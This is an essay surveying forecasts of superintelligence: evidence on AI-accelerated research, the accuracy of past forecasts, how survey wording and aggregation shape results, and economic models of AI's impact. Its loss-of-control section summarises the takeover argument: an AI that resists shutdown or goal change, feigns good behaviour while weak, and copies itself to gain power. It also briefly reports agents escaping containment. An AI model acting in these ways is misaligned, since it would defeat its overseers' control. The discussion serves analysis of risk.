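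This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models became far more capable. The ratio of seven is large partly because the earlier rate was so close to zero. If loss had been falling by 0.05 per year until February, the recent pace would have been only about three times as fast.

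One explanation for that slow start does not involve AI assistance. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that solving the problem around March 2026 let it apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use computing power it could not use before. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model released around then as the product of two years of research. Pachocki's outlook gives this explanation some support, because he says a burst of advances in training, with AI contributing, could happen as early as 2027.

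The measurement may also be at fault. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that the test material is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into units between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Two broader capability indexes, including Epoch's, show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis, published on December 5, that models differ in how well they turn additional output, such as longer reasoning, into better answers. If so, a model could predict text much better without scoring much higher on capability measures.

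The record is good evidence that something about OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026, but poor evidence that AI caused the improvement. Acceleration can have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a recent acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

### Measurements that would decide the matter

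The most useful missing number is how much computing power Anthropic has used for experiments each month since 2024, excluding training and serving customers. If this usage stayed near its trend, Tadepalli's explanation fails and METR's 80% becomes much more credible. If it rose to at least twice the trend, AI's direct contribution is smaller than the November forecasts assume.

For pretraining, OpenAI could publish the training compute behind each of its 13 models. Researchers could then calculate how much compute different generations need to reach the same loss, which would distinguish gains due to better algorithms from gains due to larger training runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models, so the same comparison might be possible at a second company. The two companies' raw scores couldn't be compared, though,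 because their test material differs.

Later data will also help distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI was using up a backlog of research and spare chips, its loss should soon fall more slowly. If AI systems doing research caused the break, the faster decline should continue or steepen as the models improve. Later values of Anthropic's index can be used to test dprkay's reading in the same way, if METR or another outside group keeps dating the unreleased models.

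The surveys would be easier to interpret if all three companies asked the same trade-off question, with the same older model as the alternative. An experiment would be better still, because it would measure AI's effect on research directly instead of relying on people's impressions of how fast they work. A company could randomly assign some research teams to work with a year-old model for two months, give every team the same number of chips, and compare how much each team's discoveries reduced the cost of training. This could slow a company that is racing its competitors, and two months may be too short for the best ideas to produce results.

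## How far forecasts of superintelligence can be trusted

The current forecasts that predict the earliest arrival of superintelligence rely heavily on a few months of evidence from one company. One way to judge these forecasts, and those that predict later dates, is to see how past forecasts turned out. Forecasts of superintelligence itself can be scored only once their dates have passed, so most of the record concerns smaller steps, such as benchmark scores.

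### Predictions whose dates have come

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. His forecast of 1985 was wrong by at least four decades.

In the same year, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century. He was also wrong, but his wording allowed for that, since someone who makes ten such predictions at 60% each should expect four to fail. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

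Simon's and Good's predictions show that leading researchers can be decades too early. But famous predictions are a poor sample of past forecasts, because people remember bold claims better than cautious ones.

*AI 2027* is a better test because it made many specific predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored 15 measurable ones for 2025, and some of their results are below.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
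|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | October |

Their headline result, that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, comes from giving each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. They prefer the lower figure because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than other measures are. That is reasonable, but they were assessing their own forecast and chose the weighting themselves.

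The score for coding time horizons is even less clear. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the chart they published, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo did not score the scenario's descriptive predictions numerically, but they judged most of them to be on pace. One exception was the top company's lead over its rivals, which was 3–9 months in the scenario and 0–2 months by their estimate.

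*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and described superintelligence by the end of 2027, about 2.7 years later. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take a little over four years and end in mid-2029, a delay of only about a year and a half.

Other short-range forecasts of AI have done fairly well. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also reports a large miss on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

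The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is hard to interpret without probabilities, because a forecaster can raise their hit rate by predicting only likely events.

### 2047 or 2116

The wording of a question can affect longer-range forecasts more than what the respondents know. The clearest case is the largest survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. It emailed everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with working addresses, and that each was offered $50.

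For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, by the same standard of better and cheaper work. The researchers told both groups to ignore jobs that require a human by definition, such as jury service, and to consider what was feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

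Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

The two dates should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than HLMI, yet respondents put it 69 years later. Earlier rounds of the survey had the same inconsistency.

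| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Different people answered each question, so the gap does not mean that any individual contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused it, but the questions differed in two other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particular difficult job may make full automation seem further away than thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

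A smaller change to the question also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years (about 2040), and the second group's within 34 years (about 2057). Nobody knows which date is closer to what the researchers believed.

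The survey also asked about something nearer to superintelligence, though only 282 people answered that question. Assuming HLMI exists, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow within two years, and a 60% chance within thirty. Machines counted as vastly better if they were either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a system no smarter than a person could qualify on price.

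Any date for superintelligence derived from these answers depends on whether respondents were asked about tasks or occupations. A 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 60% chance of vastly better machines within thirty years of it give roughly a 30% chance by 2077. Starting from 2116, the date for occupations, gives 30% by 2146.

In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organization RAND, still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The survey's respondents had seen ChatGPT but none of the AI agents or major proofs that came later, so the survey is now better evidence of how people answer such questions than of when superintelligence will arrive.

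### A vote share reported as a probability

Researchers can also misread their own question, as happened with the LEAP survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The paper's first release stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario.

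But respondents had forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best match in 2030, rather than that chance. A share of votes is different from a probability. For example, a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has only a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to say so anyway. Her best estimate of the share is

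$$0.1 \times 90\% + 0.9 \times 15\% = 22.5\%$$

A colleague thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. Averaged over both outcomes, the colleague expects 23% of the panel to choose it. The two forecasters give almost the same answer, although one thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as the other does.

Readers pointed out the mistake, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, corrected the text. The institute now describes 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Even with the correction, the results don't show what the experts believed, because some of them probably answered the simpler question about probability. At least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

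The institute had a good reason for its wording, because in 2030 it can score each forecast against the panel's votes but can't score a private opinion about whether progress was "rapid". Asking for both the probability and the expected vote would have avoided the confusion. The mistake affected only one of 18 questions, though that question was among the few about AI progress as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question on AGI still depends on a panel vote, but the answer is at least a probability.

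### When forecasters expected too little

Simon overestimated AI progress, but many recent forecasters have underestimated it. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and tried to persuade one another. Outcomes are now known for 38 questions. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* report, shows the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

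| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Faster progress in language models would have caused all four of these failures, so they are not separate. The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so the failures also don't show that forecasters underestimate technology in general. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median expert had predicted 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million.

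Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

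The tournament's most important result for superintelligence is that people who did well on the short-range questions did not tend toward any particular view of long-term risk. A good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks is therefore little help in deciding whose view of the next few decades to trust. One question that will be decided in 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

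#### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematics problems, six of them then unsolved, each with a $1 million prize. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The median forecast of 17 people on the website Metaculus had been December 2035 (*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, 2024), although that question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

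Scientific American noted that some mathematicians might call the result a loophole. The proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows but which was not what many experts had in mind. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) describes a later AI-assisted proof that needs no such force. That month, mathematicians also used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems.

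The 60% forecast was not badly wrong, since it treated success as more likely than not. The forecast for 2030, about 20%, looks much worse. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If the 2026 proofs count, the 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.16, and the 20% forecast scores 0.64.

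However, such solutions may not count by 2030, because LEAP's question requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, describes the institute's conditions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and the solution must win general acceptance. The Poincaré conjecture was the only problem solved before 2026, and the institute announced that its solution had met these conditions only seven years after publication. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance that the question's requirements would be met by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

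| Forecast for 2030 | Brier score if Clay recognizes a solution by then | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP median, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If the institute takes seven years again, the panel's doubts about 2030 will officially count as correct, even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Some panelists may have given low numbers because of the two-year rule rather than because they doubted AI, so the 20% is weaker evidence of pessimism than it seems.

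### Disagreement and doubt

A median also hides how much experts disagree and how unsure each of them is. LEAP measured both by asking for a range as well as a best guess. If expert $i$ expects a value of $\mu_i$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, the variance of all the forecasts combined is

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of } \sigma_i^2 + \text{variance of the } \mu_i$$

The first term is the uncertainty within each expert's forecast, and the second is the disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert predicts that AI will assist with 10% of work hours in 2030 and another predicts 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their variances average 100, and the variance between their predictions is also 100, so the total variance is 200 and the standard deviation is about 14 points. Someone who consulted only one expert would think the future was more predictable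 than the two forecasts together suggest.

This example is close to what LEAP found. Across all the questions that asked for a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters. On the real question about work hours, the median was 18%, but the middle half of the combined distribution ran from about 7% to 35%.

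Experts' professions do not explain the disagreement. When the researchers compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on questions about AI progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. The RAND report also observes that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Asking more experts would make the average more precise but wouldn't explain why they disagree.

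### Combining two forecasters

Anyone who wants a single number has to decide how much to trust each forecaster. Suppose one gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and another gives it 2%. If the first gets weight $w$ and the second gets the rest, the combined probability is

$$p = 0.5w + 0.02(1-w) = 0.02 + 0.48w$$

With equal weights, the average probability is 26%, which neither forecaster believes. The result also depends on the method of combining the forecasts. Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. The odds here are 1 to 1 and 1 to 49, so with equal weights the combined odds are 1 to 7, or a probability of 12.5%.

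| Weight on the 50% forecaster | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 12.5% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 40% |

The answer can thus be almost anything from 2% to 50%, depending on a judgment that neither forecast contains. Averaging probabilities also has a technical flaw, which Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. Even if every forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, their average forecast generally isn't. If two people each reach 70% from different evidence, the combined evidence may justify more than 70%, but their average is still 70%.

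The tournament found no link between short-range accuracy and long-range views, so a track record gives little basis for choosing $w$. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI may now forecast as well as the best people, but better forecasters would not remove the problem, because nobody can check an AI's long-range forecasts any sooner than a person's.

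The weights can change if the two forecasters disagree about something that will be known earlier. Suppose the first gives an 80% chance that AI will run a month-long software project alone by mid-2027, and the second gives 20%. If it happens, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the first forecaster by four. With equal starting weights, $w$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the combined probability from 26% to about 40%. If it doesn't happen, $w$ falls to 0.2 and the combined probability to about 12%. This makes a forecast with such intermediate predictions much more useful than one that gives only a date.

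### What a forecast is still good for

Many decisions do not need an exact probability. Suppose a government's plan to secure AI companies against theft is worth its cost if superintelligence has at least a 5% chance of arriving before 2028. The averaged probability $p$ passes 5% once $w$ is above about 0.06, so even someone who strongly favors the 2% forecaster should support the plan. A drastic measure that is worthwhile only above 40% needs a $w$ of about 0.8. People who disagree about the date can therefore agree on the security plan while still arguing about the drastic measure.

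RAND recommends using forecasts of superintelligence roughly as military planners use contingencies. Planners prepare for a plausible and serious attack without first agreeing on its probability. RAND also recommends choosing in advance which events should make people reconsider. Its examples are AI that can complete, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would count against the assumptions behind forecasts of a later arrival.

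Forecasts would also be more useful if they were conditional on what people do. An official who hears that superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by some date can't tell whether a given policy would change that chance. Asking forecasters for one estimate with the policy and another without it would at least show how much difference they expect it to make. Both estimates would still depend on the wording of the question and the choice of forecasters. But the difference between them may be more reliable than either one, since a forecaster who is too optimistic about AI would probably be too optimistic in both cases.

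## How much superintelligence would change society

People who agree on when superintelligence will arrive can still disagree about what it will do. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, expect AI to bring a century of technical progress within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society only as fast as people and organizations adopt it, which has usually taken decades with new technologies. Bostrom, and more emphatically Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warn that people could lose control of a superintelligence and die out. Much of the disagreement is about how a system turns intelligence into results, and what could slow or stop it.

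### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate their claim by imagining the last hundred years happening ten times as fast, starting in 1925. People land on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope such a decade would bring longer lives and material abundance, but they also worry about it because human thought and institutional schedules would not speed up with the technology.

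Their argument starts from the total amount of research being done. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that in early 2025 the amount of research AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year, because effective training compute was growing tenfold and the computing power for running models 2.5-fold. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a small share of research, but once AI does as much as people do, the total starts to grow at close to AI's pace.

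To find out how much effort a compressed century would take, they use a standard formula from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $S$ is research effort, $\alpha$ is a constant, and the left side is the growth rate of technology. They set $\lambda$ to 0.75, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and $\beta$ to 2.4, because each advance makes the next one harder. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology then grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast, effort must immediately rise 21.5-fold and then grow by 40% a year. After ten years, effort would be 21.5 × 1.4<sup>10</sup>, or about 620, times its original level.

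In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Under the formula, that growth is equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could still advance quickly even if drug trials took as long as ever. AI could also do the equivalent of millions of years of thinking about which experiments would be most useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for physical limits, and the increase in the conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger.

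That margin depends heavily on the formula used. In a footnote, they try a version suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers gradually run out of work that can be done in parallel. The same ten-million-fold increase then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that with this formula "the case no longer seems clear". The compressed century therefore assumes that more thinking can keep making up for a shortage of experiments.

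MacAskill and Moorhouse expect factories to follow. A robot that costs $100,000 and works around the clock could do manual work worth $250,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could spend the proceeds on more robots. They call the result an "industrial explosion". It requires robots much more dexterous than those of 2025, whose dexterity they compared to that of an extremely drunk person.

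### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" technologies include important ones such as electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a new capability leads quickly to large effects. Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and developers turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the products, and only later do people change how they live and work to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the later stages.

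For example, suppose an AI diagnoses every illness better than any doctor. A hospital still has to connect it to patient records, regulators have to approve it, insurers have to decide who pays for its mistakes, and the staff have to reorganize their work. These steps cause delays that are not due to a lack of intelligence in the AI.

History supports those who expect modest change. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Growth did not speed up even though a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), by the economist Charles Jones, gives the example of radiologists. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said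 in 2016 that people should stop training them, but there are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

Recent employment data are harder to interpret. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall, but the fall was not strongly linked to which firms had adopted AI. Both results are compatible with slow adoption. They provide little evidence about the effects of superintelligence, because the AI involved could not do most jobs without people.

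AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow adoption and the speed limits. A superintelligence might not have to wait for existing firms to change, because it could run new ones. That would remove some delays, but not the ones involved in getting permits, customers and machinery. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues instead that AI can differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first.

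Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend the argument about adoption to misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organization to adopt AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that the amount of harm depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. They would rather strengthen the defenses of hospitals, power grids and other targets than restrict models, since they think openly available models would catch up within a few months at most. This reasoning assumes that the danger comes from people who misuse AI, and that the AI itself stays under human control.

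### Loss of control

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reject that assumption. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve if someone switches the system off or changes its goal.
3. Developers do not know how to reliably give a superintelligence the goals they intend.
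4. A superintelligence with other goals would therefore have reason to take control from people, and it would be better than they are at planning, persuasion, hacking and inventing technology.

For the third step, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train AI without designing its motives, so its goals may be only loosely related to what they rewarded. Similarly, evolution favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no calories. Bostrom adds that a system with the wrong goals would have reason to behave well while it was still weak, so good behavior in tests is poor evidence of what it would do later.

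Bostrom spends much of his book on ways to avoid this outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain, and expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. They argue that the AI could take the land, energy and materials that people need for some other use, even if it did not hate them. They do not claim to know how it would win, just as someone playing a top chess program can expect to lose without being able to predict the program's moves.

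The comparison with chess is also the part of the argument most open to criticism. Both chess players start with the same pieces, whereas a new AI would have no army or factories and would depend on people for electricity. A chess program with only a king and a pawn would lose to a competent amateur with a full set. The fourth step assumes that a superintelligence could use its intelligence to gain power before people stopped it. It might earn money online, copy itself to other computers and hire people to do physical work. The more that companies and governments had already handed over to AI, the less it would have to acquire, so fast adoption would bring the benefits sooner but also make this scenario more dangerous.

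Current systems provide limited evidence about superintelligence. The OpenAI agents that escaped containment worked against their developers' wishes, but only to complete an assignment. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because of the models' limits, so its judgment is not evidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

### A model of bottlenecks

Economists can make part of the dispute between the first two positions precise. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treats the economy as a large number of tasks that combine into total output:

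$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$Y$ is total output and $y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ done. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the tasks are complements, like cooking and serving in a restaurant, where extra cooks add little if there is only one waiter.

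With $\sigma$ = 0.5, which makes the tasks strong complements, the formula becomes much simpler:

$$Y = \frac{1}{\text{average of } 1/y_i}$$

Suppose every $y_i$ starts at 1, so output is also 1. If AI then makes half of the tasks free and unlimited, $1/y_i$ falls to zero for those tasks. The average of $1/y_i$ across all tasks falls to 0.5, so output only doubles. If AI makes 90% of tasks unlimited, the average falls to 0.1 and output rises tenfold.

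These figures assume that people do no more of the remaining tasks than before. If workers whose tasks AI has taken over can move to the remaining tasks, output rises further. When AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and output is 4.

| Share of tasks that become unlimited | Output if the remaining tasks stay at 1 | Output if freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
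|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit in the model | No limit in the model |

The second column fits an economy in which bookkeepers can't easily become nurses or electricians, and the third one in which they can.

The model gives the size of the increase but not how long it takes, which depends on how quickly people adopt AI. A tenfold rise over 30 years means growth of about 8% a year, which would be extraordinary. Over a century it means 2.3% a year, which is close to what the United States has had since 1870. Someone could therefore accept that AI will take over 90% of tasks and still expect ordinary growth.

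The results are also very sensitive to $\sigma$. Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, about half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives the same 19% for half the tasks if $\sigma$ is 0.2 and the remaining tasks stay at 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.8, output rises to 16 times its original level. Estimates of $\sigma$ from past data may not apply to an economy with superintelligence, because superintelligence could find new ways around a shortage.

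Jones warns that bottlenecks, which slow the benefits of AI, may speed up its risks. In the earlier case, where $\sigma$ is 0.5 and every task starts at 1, output rises by 10% if AI makes a tenth of the tasks ten times as productive. If an attacker instead cuts a tenth of the tasks, such as electricity and payments, to a tenth of their normal level, output falls by 47%.

### When machines can do the last tasks too

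As long as people still do some tasks, each added machine raises output by less than the one before. Suppose machines do half the tasks and people the other half, with $\sigma$ still at 0.5. Doubling the machines raises output from 1 to 1.33, and doubling them again raises it to 1.6. However many machines are added, output can't rise above 2.

If machines do all the work, human labor no longer limits growth. Each doubling of the machines doubles output, and part of that output can be more machines, so growth depends on how fast machines can build machines. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, automated factories double in number every two and a half years, which would multiply them by 16 in a decade. If machines also do all the research, they improve as they multiply, and growth can keep accelerating until land, minerals or energy eventually limit it.

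The most detailed attempt to predict when this change will happen is Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They estimate that US business productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only when the last bottlenecks disappear. The paper is a preliminary draft and relies on ChatGPT to identify which tasks were automated in the past.

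Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in this model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas investors would aim them at the bottlenecks, where a solution is worth most. The model also leaves out AI workers, which a company can add much faster than human ones. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which growth explodes even though the tasks are strong complements, partly because data from automated tasks help automate others and never wear out. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), by contrast, human labor remains necessary, however much computing power there is, if even one essential physical task cannot be automated at any price.

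ASI is defined by cognitive tasks, so it could exist without good robots, which would leave the economy somewhere in the middle of the table. But it would presumably be very good at designing robots. The compressed century is therefore most plausible if physical work is automated within a few years of thinking, and the normal-technology view if that takes several decades.

### What economists forecast

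Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public how AI would affect the American economy. They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
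- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth for 2045–2049 and of the share of adults who will have a job or be looking for one in 2050. That share was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

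| Group | Growth, overall forecast | Growth, rapid scenario | Participation, overall forecast | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% |

For 2025–2029, the economists forecast economic growth of 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario, with the moderate scenario in between. Even in the slow scenario, they expect labor force participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050, mostly because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues compare this with the rapid scenario and attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI.

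These forecasts fall far short of a compressed century. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect total factor productivity, a rough measure of technical progress, to grow by 2.5% a year by 2050. MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century would require about 12.5% a year. The economists' main reason for expecting less growth is that adoption is slow, and they cite electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents.

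The median forecasts leave out a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full distributions for the rapid scenario, they found a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% in 2050 and about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labor force. The respondents may also be unusual, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The rapid scenario probably falls short of ASI, so the economists might forecast larger changes for a system that far exceeded people at everything.

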